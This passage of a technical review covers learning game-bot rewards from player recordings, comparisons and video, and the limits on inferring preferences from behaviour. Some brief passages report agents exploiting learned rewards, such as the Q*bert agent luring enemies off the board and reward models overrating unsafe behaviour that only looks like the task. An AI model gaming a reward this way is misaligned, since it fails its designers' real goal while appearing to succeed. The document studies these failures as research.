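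The formula explains the difference, because it can only strengthen behaviour that the agent already shows. Before reinforcement learning, only 1% of the agent's successful runs to the right pad began at the starting points on the right-hand side. Half of all runs began there, so in half of its training the agent almost never earned the full reward. An agent that learned perfectly from the other half and nothing from this one would succeed 50% of the time, so a rate of 40% is about what we would expect.

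The 300 chosen recordings had made the agent more reliable but narrowed its range of routes. To check this, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to the original clone, which took more varied routes. Its progress towards the two pads was more even but slower, and it ended at a lower success rate.

Jelley and colleagues solved this by adding a step called preference fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They had the agent copy the 20% of training runs that the reward model scored highest. The agent then went to the right-hand pad often enough for reinforcement learning to work, and after one day of training, the same amount as before, it reached that pad in nearly every run. The extra step also made training more efficient for the left-hand pad.

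A programmed rule, rather than a person, compared these runs. The rule was always consistent, and it judged only which pad the agent reached and how fast, both of which a program can check. A designer judging whether a bot is considerate would be less consistent, and Jelley and colleagues expect real feedback to be noisier, so the figure of 100 comparisons is a best case. The experiment is good evidence that comparisons can pick out one behaviour from those that players have already shown. But a bot that always takes the right pad may still annoy its teammates when the opposing team is waiting on that side.

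### Making a strong agent play like a person

Christiano and colleagues trained agents from comparisons without first teaching them to play. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues added imitation as a first stage, which Jelley and colleagues say made learning from preferences more efficient. A person's judgement is more useful when both clips show an agent doing something sensible. Ibarz and colleagues also assumed that people always prefer the human demonstration, and more recent work uses the same assumption.

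*Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) starts instead with an agent that already scores well. Many game companies can train one, because a game engine can easily run huge numbers of practice matches. But such an agent lacks the style of a particular group of players, such as cautious beginners or people who hunt for achievements. The paper's method, ALIGN-GAP, tries to teach that style from only ten recorded episodes.

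It first trains a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula on pairs of short stretches of play, one from the human recordings and one from the agent, always marking the human stretch as the winner. Nobody judges the pairs, so the reward model is trained only to prefer play that looks like the recordings.

Using this score directly as the reward often ruined the agent, which forgot how to play as its goal suddenly changed. Liu and colleagues made two adjustments. One, which they call calibration, subtracts the score that the original agent's actions would have earned in the same situations:

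R_cal(τ) = R(τ) − R(τ′)

Here R is the reward model's score, τ is what the agent does now, and τ′ is the same stretch with the original agent's actions put in. Habits that the agent already shares with the recorded players earn about zero, so training concentrates on the differences. The other adjustment introduces the new goal gradually:

reward = (1 − α) · r_game + α · R_cal

r_game is the game's own reward, and α rises from 0 to 1 during training.

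Liu and colleagues report that the method matched the target style better than the alternatives on 17 of 21 tasks. Twelve of the tasks involved simulated bodies that run, walk or hop. In one, the target to imitate earned 125 points. A clone trained from scratch on the ten episodes fell about 126 points short, so it had learned essentially nothing, while ALIGN-GAP came within half a point. In another, the agent trained directly on the reward model missed all of the roughly 105 points it should have earned, while ALIGN-GAP missed less than one.

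The problem is that the "human" data for the twelve movement tasks came from other agents standing in for people. The researchers trained these stand-ins on the usual reward, which has separate parts for staying upright, moving forward and saving effort, but with different weights. Human evaluators ranked the results by how closely they resembled the stand-ins' behavior, and their rankings agreed closely with rankings based on the stand-ins' rewards (a correlation of 0.87). This supports the scoring method, but the evaluators were judging resemblance to trained agents rather than to people.

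The other nine tasks used Atari recordings from a Google collection best known as a log of artificial agents learning to play. An algorithm sorted the recordings into three styles per game. In *Space Invaders*, one style was to attack mainly the second and fourth columns of invaders, and another was to attack the left side of the screen. In *Pac-Man*, the original agent scored 2,252 points and one set of recordings averaged 148. After ALIGN-GAP, the agent finished within 134 points of the recordings, losing most of its original score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a similar score doesn't guarantee a similar style.

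The experiments show that ten recordings can be enough to pull a capable agent towards another program's way of playing. The assumption behind the method should worry a designer more than the choice of test data. A reward model trained to distinguish people from bots will reward any trait that marks a player as human, including the slow reactions and poor aim of the people in the archive. Some players may enjoy a teammate who makes mistakes, but the method would produce one whether or not players liked it.

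### Tasks without a score

Real human judgements play a larger part in the *Minecraft*-based BASALT competitions. The organisers chose four tasks for which they expected a reward to be hard to write (*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, 2021). An agent has to find a cave, make a waterfall and take a picture of it, build a pen and herd a pair of animals into it, or build a house in a village in the style of its neighbours without damaging the village. A program can check whether water is falling, but it would be hard to write one that judges whether the picture is good.

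*BEDD*, by Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, released the project's data, which include 361 hours of people doing the four tasks, in nearly 14,000 videos, and 3,049 comparisons by 65 paid judges. Each judge watched videos of two players attempting the same task, said which had done better and why, and answered more specific questions, such as which player seemed more human. The players in the demonstrations knew the task and were trying to do it, so their actions are better evidence of what people wanted than the actions in an archive of ordinary matches.

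*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 competition that produced the ratings below. TrueSkill, a rating system that works much like chess ratings, turned the judges' choices into a score for each agent.

| Player | Method | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Two expert people | | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | Hand-written steps and object detectors, with a clone to move around | 0.73 |
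| UniTeam (second) | Finds the most similar recorded moment and copies what the player did next | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | Cloning, with more weight on rare actions | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | Plain cloning | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation combined with a reward learned from comparisons | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation, then a reward learned from comparisons | −0.38 |
| Random agent | Random actions | −1.35 |

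People did far better than every agent. Teams that used improved forms of copying took second and third place, while the two teams in the table that tried to learn a reward from comparisons finished slightly below plain cloning. This seems to count against the approach that worked in *Bleeding Edge*.

The competition's rules limited that approach, however. The organisers retrained each finalist's agent for at most four days on a single graphics card, with no more than ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks. The paid judges spent 273 hours on 3,049 comparisons, or more than five minutes on each. At that pace, ten hours allows only about 110 comparisons, fewer than 30 per task. Comparisons made for training could be quicker, because the judges also had several questions to answer. Even so, designers may need to allow much more than the half-minute or so per comparison that Jelley and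 colleagues did, because judging whether a house suits its village takes much longer than seeing which pad an agent reached.

The judges' detailed answers also show why a simple test of success would not be enough. GoUp's agent made waterfalls nearly as reliably as the expert players, but was much worse than them at choosing a place for the waterfall and taking a good picture. The researchers also note that a random agent can do well on the question of which player caused the least harm, presumably because it achieves so little.

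Judges also have to see a difference before they can express a preference. They called 80% of pairs a draw in 2021, compared with 27% to 44% in 2022, depending on the task. The agents had improved by 2022, but the organisers had also changed how they recruited judges, so the two causes are hard to separate. In both years the judges only watched the agents and did not play alongside them.

### Why human play makes for better partners

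The best argument for copying human players comes from games in which an agent has to cooperate with people. An agent can instead learn through self-play, by playing with copies of itself. This is enough in chess or Go, because a sound strategy holds up against any opponent. But cooperative games may have many equally good conventions, and people use only a few of them. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example, since agents that invented a way of talking among themselves would almost certainly not arrive at English.

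Micah Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in 2019 with a game based on *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. They trained a model to copy human players, then used reinforcement learning to train an agent with that model as its partner. The agent worked better with real people than agents trained by self-play.

A 2026 herding experiment supports the same conclusion. For *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming*, bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues had 62 students each herd virtual cows into a circle with one of three artificial partners. The partners differed only in how they chose which cow to chase. One followed simple rules that the researchers had derived from human play, such as going next for the cow at the smallest angle from its current position. The other two had learned by reinforcement learning, one alongside the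 rule-based partner and the other through self-play. Teams with the rule-based partner behaved most like pairs of people, followed by teams whose partner had trained alongside it, then the self-play teams.

This comparison somewhat favours the rule-based partner, because the researchers built its rules from human behaviour and then measured resemblance to human pairs. A partner that resembles a human is also not necessarily the one people prefer. The middle result is still informative, because the second and third partners had the same kind of network and the same reward but practised with different partners.

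*Diplomacy* is a harder test. Seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. They all move at once, so they do better if they can anticipate and support each other. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves. An earlier agent trained by self-play was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game it played poorly with anyone except copies of itself. Starting self-play from a model trained to imitate human players helped, but the agent still drifted away from human conventions.

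Bakhtin and colleagues therefore kept the clone in use throughout. Their agent maximises

u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ h)

where u(π) is the expected reward of the policy π, h is the cloned human policy, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The number λ sets the price of behaving unlike a person. If Q(a) is the value of a move, the best policy under this formula is

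π(a) ∝ h(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

If people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B is worth one point more, an agent with λ = 10 plays B about 11% of the time. With λ = 1 it plays B 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.1 it almost always plays B. The agent never plays a move to which the clone assigns zero probability, however valuable the move is, which keeps the agent within conventions that people recognise.

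A little of this pressure doesn't make an agent weaker. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), an agent with λ = 0.1 predicted people's *Diplomacy* moves as accurately as the clone did and scored much higher. With λ = 0.001, the agent was at least as strong as agents without this pressure, and its play was much closer to people's.

Bakhtin and colleagues extended this approach by using different values of λ for different purposes. When their agent, Diplodocus, predicts the other players, it uses a range of values to cover people who play by habit, people who calculate, and those in between. It chooses its own moves with a low value, so it can expect human play from others without having to imitate it. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had six human players and one artificial one, all anonymous. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest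 average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games.

Those scores depended partly on whether people chose to cooperate with the agent, so they are better evidence of its qualities as a partner than a chess score would be. But nobody asked the players whether they would want to play with it again. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* comes closer to answering the designer's question because it had people rank three AI partners. Most ranked the highest-scoring one first, but it averaged 476 points against 370 and 356 for the other two, so people may have preferred it for its results as much as for what it was like to play with.

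The agents in *Overcooked* and *Diplomacy* use the recordings to predict what their partners will do, and choose their own actions to earn a reward rather than simply copying the recorded players. This is a more promising use of the designer's archive, because years of matches show directly how people behave. The designer could clone the recorded players, have the new bot practise with those clones, and penalise it for straying too far from how people play. The bot would still need a reward while it practised, and in *Overcooked* and *Diplomacy* that reward came from the rules of the game.

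## Can a reward be inferred from what players did?

For a teammate bot, the designer would have to infer a reward from the archive. An inferred reward carries over to new maps, and it could also let the bot outdo the recorded players, because the bot can keep finding better ways to earn it after matching them.

Early methods described each situation by a list of features, such as the distance to the nearest teammate, and gave each feature a weight. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains that a reward defined this way can transfer between scenarios that share those features. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that a learned reward can transfer even if the data don't determine the exact reward, as long as the recordings come from environments where actions have sufficiently different effects. An archive that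 covers many maps and characters may therefore be more useful than one of the same size from a single map.

### Matching the recorded play

The best-known method comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It assumes that a person takes a route ζ with probability

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z

Here f(ζ) adds up the features along the route and θ holds their weights, so θ · f(ζ) is the route's total reward. Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all possible routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and one more unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. This is the Boltzmann-rational assumption applied to whole routes. "Maximum entropy" means that the distribution spreads probability across routes as evenly as the recorded features allow.

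Suppose players cross a three-by-three grid from the bottom-left corner to the top-right, moving only up or right. Four of the six possible routes pass through the centre, where an injured teammate is lying. The recorded players go through the centre in nine matches out of ten. The reward has one feature, whether the route visits the teammate, with weight w.

1. Start with w = 0. All six routes are equally likely, so the model expects a visit in 4/6, or 67%, of matches.
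2. Subtract this from the recorded rate: 0.90 − 0.67 = 0.23. The difference is the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change w to make the recordings more likely.
3. Raise w by 0.23. The model now expects a visit in 72% of matches.
4. Repeat until the difference disappears. This happens at w = ln 4.5, or about 1.50, where each route through the centre is 4.5 times as likely as each route around it.

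A real game has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the goal. The goal gets the number 1. Every other square gets the sum of the numbers on the squares the player could move to next, multiplied by exp(reward) for the square itself. With w = 1.50, the grid looks like this:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 1 | 1 (goal) |
| Middle | 10 | 9 (teammate) | 1 |
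| Bottom | 20 (start) | 10 | 1 |

The numbers give the probability of each move. From the left-hand square of the middle row, the player moves right to the teammate with probability 9/10 and up with probability 1/10. Following these probabilities forward from the start gives the model's expected number of visits to each square, which step 2 uses.

If the teammate is now in the top-left corner, which only one route reaches, a clone may still head for the centre. The inferred reward predicts that players would visit the teammate 47% of the time, but an agent trained to maximise that reward would visit every time. The agent would do better than the recorded players if they skipped the teammate by mistake in one match out of ten, but worse if they had a good reason that the feature list leaves out, such as a nearby enemy.

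The weight also depends on how the researcher assumes people choose. If players choose one move at a time, by comparing the best total reward still available after each move, the same recordings give a weight of ln 9, or about 2.20. Ziebart and colleagues object to move-by-move models because they give equally good routes different probabilities. In their example, two of three equally good routes share their first stretch, so the model gives those two 25% each and the third 50%.

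They tested their method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The method used a fifth of the trips to learn weights for 22 features of roads and turns. On the remaining trips, its predicted routes shared 79% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 72% for a model that always chose the fastest route. This shows that an inferred reward can predict what people do, but nobody asked the drivers whether they liked those routes.

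Gleave and Toyer's 2022 tutorial, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calls a later version of the method the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning. But a model that matches the recorded features also matches the players' average performance, mistakes included. To do better than the players, a method needs some sign of which play was good.

### Learning from the order of good and bad play

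*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that infers a reward from ranked demonstrations. It takes a list of demonstrations from worst to best and looks for a reward under which the better ones score higher. If three runs that break 5, 10 and 20 bricks are ranked in that order, a reward for each broken brick explains the ranking. A run that breaks 40 would score higher still under the same reward, even though nobody has recorded one.

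A network scores each short stack of frames, and these scores are added up over a stretch of play. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula to raise the totals of stretches from better runs. For most games, Brown and colleagues cut 12 ranked runs into 6,000 pairs of short stretches. They covered the game's score and the number of lives so that the network couldn't read them. They then trained an agent on the learned reward for 50 million frames.

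The researchers first ranked the runs by the game's score. In a separate test, they paid online workers to watch pairs of runs and pick the better one. The table gives the resulting agents' average scores and how often the workers' majority choice agreed with the game's score.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by score | Workers' accuracy | T-REX, ranked by workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
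| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

With rankings based on the score, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. With the workers' rankings, it did so in five and scored almost nothing in Enduro. The accuracy of the workers' rankings alone doesn't explain these results, since T-REX did well in Beam Rider with 63% accuracy and badly in Pong with 80%. In a more controlled test on a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated ranking errors in up to about 15% of pairs.

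A high score also doesn't show that the method found the right goal. In Q*bert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, but the agent still scored highly by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick absent from the demonstrations. In Pong, the learned reward came to favour long games without a clear winner.

The demonstrations in the table came from partly trained agents. Brown and colleagues also used recordings of human novices in five games, again ranked by score. T-REX beat the best novice in three, for example scoring 20,000 against 4,210 in Video Pinball. It failed in Ms Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge, where players must navigate mazes and balance several aims.

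The game's score measured success in all these tests and supplied the ranking in most of them, so the tests show that T-REX can often recover a goal the researchers already knew. Even the paid workers judged skill, not which player they would want on their team. Ranking matches by who won would probably just teach the bot to win, so the designer could instead ask people to rank a dozen matches by how good a teammate someone had been, which would take at most 66 pairwise comparisons.

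T-REX can sometimes work without a judge to rank the demonstrations. For a simulated running robot, the researchers ranked a learning agent's runs by when it produced them, assuming that later runs were better. A new agent trained on this ranking ran about four times as far as the best run in the weakest set of demonstrations, a similar result to training with a correct ranking. The designer could similarly sort each player's matches by date. The reward would then favour whatever changes in their play as they gain experience, which could include less patience with beginners as well as better aim.

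### Rewards from video alone

T-REX doesn't use the players' inputs, so it can learn from video. Other methods infer a reward from video without a ranking, although each method's reward measures something different.

In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, a 2018 paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues turned a single playthrough into a series of checkpoints, one every 16 frames. The agent earned 0.5 each time its screen was similar enough to one of the next two checkpoints. Comparing raw images doesn't work well because YouTube videos differ in colour, size and cropping, so the researchers trained a network on three videos of each game to predict how far apart in time two frames were, and how far a frame was from a snippet of sound. To do this, the network had to recognise events such as collecting a key.

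Without any reward from the game, the agent averaged 37,233 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,743 for an average person. In Pitfall! it averaged 54,912, compared with 6,464. But the people in the four Pitfall! videos scored between 27,334 and 114,000, so the agent did not outscore all of the players in the videos. The reward measures how far the agent has got along one person's route, so it would also reward the agent for following that person's pointless detours.

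MineCLIP instead measures how well video matches words. In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained it on 640,000 short clips from narrated Minecraft videos, each paired with what the narrator was saying. The designer types a goal such as "shear a sheep", and the reward is how well the agent's latest 16 frames match that text. The preference therefore comes from the designer, while the model learns from the recordings what the words look like in the game.

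On eight tasks that the game could check, agents trained with MineCLIP and a signal for final success did about as well overall as agents trained with hand-written rewards. Results on individual tasks varied widely. The MineCLIP agents succeeded 84% of the time at hunting cows, compared with 48% for the others, but only 12% of the time at shearing sheep, compared with 52%. On four tasks that a program could not check, such as digging a hole, the researchers used MineCLIP itself to determine whether the agent had succeeded. Its results matched human judgments almost perfectly on 200 runs of each task, which human judges had selected. This is good evidence that MineCLIP can classify those runs correctly, but an agent trained to raise its MineCLIP score may find ways to score well without doing the task that those runs didn't include.

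VIPER, from Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, measures how predictable the agent's play looks. A network first learns to predict the next frame of expert videos. The agent's reward is then

r_t = ln p(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t) + β · (exploration bonus)

where x_t is the frame at time t, p is the probability that the network gave to the frame that followed, and β sets the size of the bonus for trying new things. The bonus is needed because the most probable behaviour may not be typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely result of 1,000 flips is 1,000 heads, which practically never happens. In games and robot tasks, the equivalent is often standing still, since a frame that looks like the last one is easy to predict. Escontrela and colleagues saw this in simulated robot arms and reduced it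 by using only every fourth frame.

The network also learned to expect things that had nothing to do with good play. In the expert Pong videos the opponent never scored, so once the opponent did score, the agent often began to behave erratically. Covering the scoreboard helped. On seven Atari games, agents trained with VIPER earned nearly as much of the game's own reward as an agent trained on that reward directly. But the "expert" videos came from agents already trained on the game's reward, and the researchers kept only the best 100 of 1,000 episodes for each game. An archive of ordinary matches would contain much more mixed play, and VIPER would reward whatever was common in it, including leaving a teammate behind if players often did that.

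### From imitation to progress

Many of the 2025 and 2026 methods try to measure progress through a task. *TimeRewarder* (2025) learns to estimate the time between two frames of an expert video and uses this estimate to guide an agent between rare signals of success. *SOLE-R1* (2026) has a video-language model describe what has changed in a robot's task and score progress from −100 to 100, and uses that score as the only reward.

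The closest of these to the designer's problem is *Rank-Then-Act*, by Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026), which learns from recordings of Game Boy games. The researchers shuffle all but the first frame of a playthrough and train a vision-language model to put the rest back in order. Without shuffling, the model could simply give later frames higher scores. While a new agent plays, the model ranks the agent's recent frames every 15 steps, and the reward is the rank correlation between that ranking and the true order. The reward is 1 if the agent's play looks like steady progress and −1 if it seems to run backwards.

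On three levels of the puzzle game *Catrap* and on a *Kirby* game, agents trained this way succeeded more often than agents using earlier video-based rewards. The game determined success, and no player judged how the agents played. A model trained on 70 other Game Boy playthroughs also produced partly correct orderings for *Catrap*, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.75 across eight levels, compared with about zero before training. Since only the order matters, a slow agent could in principle earn as much reward as a fast one.

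Elapsed time is a reasonable guide to an expert's progress in a game, but a much less reliable one for ordinary players. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) notes that mistakes can halt or reverse progress, and trains its model on recordings in which people have marked the stages and errors. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (2026) measures progress by the share of steps completed instead of the time elapsed. According to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a model called Robometer trains on progress, success and comparisons between attempts together.

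The best test of such rewards so far comes from robotics. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots, including some in which the robot moved without making progress or undid its progress. The best models ranked whole attempts well enough to pick out good ones. But their moment-by-moment scores tracked how much of the attempt had elapsed more closely than progress on the task. None of the models indicated when the camera had missed the decisive moment.

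Liang and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tian and colleagues in which learned reward models scored robot behaviour too highly when it was unsafe or only looked like the task. Human evaluators rejected that behaviour. The designer could therefore be more confident in using a progress model to find promising matches in the archive than in training a bot on its scores.

### Using demonstrations in place of comparisons

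*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea behind maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to language models. The method trains a reward model to score each demonstration above the language model's own answer, so people don't have to compare pairs of answers. It then trains the language model on that reward and repeats both steps. As in the grid example, each update raises the reward of what the demonstrations contain and lowers the reward of what the language model currently produces.

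In one experiment, a small model learned to summarise posts by training on 10,000 demonstrations written by a larger model. Its win rate against the larger model, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 24% to 33%. But the larger model had been trained on human comparisons, so the demonstrations already reflected what people had said they preferred. In a second experiment, on dialogue, the learned reward became better overall at picking the preferred of two answers, rising from 56% to 70% on a standard test. The overall score hid a decline on the safety questions, where accuracy fell from 62% to 49%, about the same as guessing.

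A different approach is to learn how behaviour relates to goals from cases where the goals are known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on behaviour paired with the reward behind it, which avoids assuming that people choose well. On simulated robot tasks, the network inferred rewards from even very poor demonstrations as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. The method works only if the new behaviour resembles the training behaviour. To use it, the designer would need matches from players whose aims were known, perhaps from asking them after each match what they had been trying to do.

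## Why does play leave the player's preferences uncertain?

To get from what players did to what a bot should pursue on their behalf, the designer needs three assumptions:

1. Each player has goals that stay the same across the recordings.
2. The researcher knows how those goals lead to actions.
3. Those goals are the ones the bot should serve.

Copying needs none of these.

### A player who takes the scenic route

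Consider a player who can reach an objective by a scenic route or a direct one, and who takes the scenic route in 80% of matches. If the player is Boltzmann-rational,

P(scenic) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · d))

where d is how much more the player values the scenic route, and β is how reliably the player picks the more valued option. A player with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β almost always takes the preferred route. A rate of 80% means that β · d = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The recordings determine this product but not the two numbers in it.

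| Player | β | d | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a mild taste | 1 | 1.39 | Scenic |
| Careless, with a strong taste | 0.1 | 13.9 | Scenic |
| Contrary, usually picking the worse option | −1 | −1.39 | Direct |

All three players take the scenic route exactly 80% of the time, so we could not tell them apart by recording more matches. A bot that escorts only this player should take the scenic route if the player is careful or careless, and the direct route if the player is contrary. The strength of the player's preference matters when a second player prefers the direct route by a margin of 5. If we can add the two players' values, the bot should take the scenic route if the first player is careless, but the direct route if the first player is careful.

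Habit or confusion can lead a player to favor options they like less, which is the pattern a negative β describes. For example, a player may keep following a map marker along the scenic route while wishing the trip were shorter.

Changing the game doesn't necessarily help, because the change can add a new unknown along with the new observation. Suppose the designer puts a bonus on the direct route and the scenic rate falls to 71%, so that β · d is now about 0.89. This result is possible if the careful player values the bonus at 0.5, if the careless player values it at 5, or if the contrary player values it at −0.5.

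### Simplicity doesn't pick out the true goals

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* covers an easier case, in which the observed person always acts optimally. Even then, many rewards fit the recorded play. A reward of zero everywhere fits any recording, because it makes every way of playing equally good. As a heuristic, Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward that makes the observed play beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the zero reward, but *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports the criticism that the heuristic treats the recorded play as clearly better than the alternatives.

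Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that people choose well. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all of the person's biases. The researcher sees only the policy π = p(R). Any reward can fit that policy, because there is always a planner that turns the reward into π.

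The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argue that this favours the wrong answers:

- Applying a planner to a reward takes very little code, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
- Some absurd pairs are barely more complex than the policy. One describes a player who wants nothing and plays this way regardless. Another describes a player whose only wish is to press exactly the buttons they pressed.
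- Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. A player who wants the opposite of what we think, and always pursues it backwards, is therefore about as simple as the sensible explanation.

The contrary player in the table is an example of this reversal. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, people changed what they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include such differences.

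If the researcher assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever the bot does, some reward consistent with the recordings makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. This holds even if the researcher knows the player's policy and the game perfectly, so more recordings wouldn't change the result. The argument does depend on using a programming language in which steps such as reversing a sign are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

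People nevertheless judge one another's aims every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which people can't have learned from observation alone. The designer can make such assumptions too. Few people would object to assuming that players don't usually steer towards what they hate, which rules out the contrary player. It is harder to know what to assume about a player who buys thirty loot boxes (packs of random prizes) in an evening. The designer has to judge whether this reflects a strong taste or a loss of self-control, because the recordings alone don't show which.

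### When the model of the player is right

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much uncertainty about the reward would remain even if the designer had unlimited data and the right model of how players choose. For a Boltzmann-rational player with a known β, two changes to the reward leave behaviour exactly the same.

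One change is potential shaping, which gives every situation s a number Φ(s) and alters the reward for moving from s to s′:

R₂ = R₁ + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. If Φ is 10 on a bridge and 0 everywhere else, the player gains 10γ for stepping onto the bridge and loses 10 for stepping off one step later. The discounted loss is 10γ, which cancels the gain.

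The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a chest contains a sword or a potion with equal probability, and players behave as though opening it were worth 5. The sword may be worth 10 and the potion nothing, or the other way round. Recordings from this game can't show which is true.

Neither change affects how policies rank in the game where the recordings were made. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the ranking also stays the same if the researcher assumes the wrong value of β, as long as the true value is positive and the same in all situations. Confusing the careful player with the careless one therefore does little harm if the bot serves only one of them. Noisy play is also more informative than perfect play. A perfect player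 who takes the scenic route every time reveals that it is better but not by how much, so the recordings identify the best policy but don't rank the others.

### When the model is slightly wrong

These reassuring results hold only for the recorded game, and only if the model is correct. Suppose an update raises the chance of a sword from 50% to 51%. If the sword is worth 10 and the potion 0, opening the chest is now worth 5.1. But a sword worth 1,005 and a potion worth −995 would fit the old recordings equally well, and would make opening the chest worth 25. With those two values swapped, it would be worth −15.

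The same thing happens with the discount factor. If the bridge has a potential of 1,000 and we assume that γ is 0.99, the player gains 990 for stepping on. The later loss of 1,000 is worth 990 now, so the two cancel. If γ is really 0.98, the player still gains 990 but the loss is worth only 980, so every crossing seems to earn an unintended 10.

Skalse and Abate show that the problem in these examples is general. They measure the gap between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, the largest possible disagreement. If the researcher is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how the game responds to actions, none of the standard models of choice can guarantee an error below 0.5. These models are also certain to be somewhat wrong about people, who tend to discount the near future more steeply than the models allow and to weigh losses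 more heavily than gains. The algorithm will still return a definite answer, but as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, the reward implied by a wrong model need not be the person's own.

The results describe the worst case, which may be far from what usually happens. A player is unlikely to value a potion at −995, and if the designer limits both prizes to values between 0 and 10, the one-point change in the odds shifts the chest's value by at most 0.1. A related proof shows that tiny changes in the observed policy can cause large errors, but it relies on players who are almost indifferent. For example, a player who takes the scenic route 50.1% of the time appears to prefer it, and a drop to 49.9% reverses that apparent preference. Skalse and Abate think such cases are probably unusual. Their analysis also assumes a single player who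 sees everything relevant, whereas a team shooter has several players who each see only part of the match.

Recordings from games that work differently can remove some of the uncertainty. If players also open chests where the chance of a sword is 90%, the two rates together determine what each prize is worth. The designer should therefore separate the archive's matches from before and after each update and note what changed.

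### Players who learn, and what they knew

The 80% rate may also hide a change over time. Suppose the player took the scenic route in all of the first 50 matches, before discovering the direct one, and in 60% of the next 50. The average is 80%, but the fitted value of 1.39 describes neither period. After the discovery, β · d was only ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that even methods that account for people's mistakes have generally assumed a policy that doesn't change. That assumption is a poor fit for an archive where many players are still learning the game.

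Fatigue causes a similar error. If a player chooses more carelessly late in the evening, a model with a fixed β will estimate that the player's preferences have weakened. Skalse and Abate's result about a wrong β doesn't cover a β that varies between situations.

Players also act on beliefs that the log doesn't record. Someone who avoids a bridge may dislike it or may wrongly believe that an enemy is waiting there. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem of ambiguous rewards to these beliefs, since the same behaviour can fit several beliefs about how the world works. Sometimes the belief is correct, but the log leaves out its source. A player who turns back for no visible reason may have heard a warning over voice chat.

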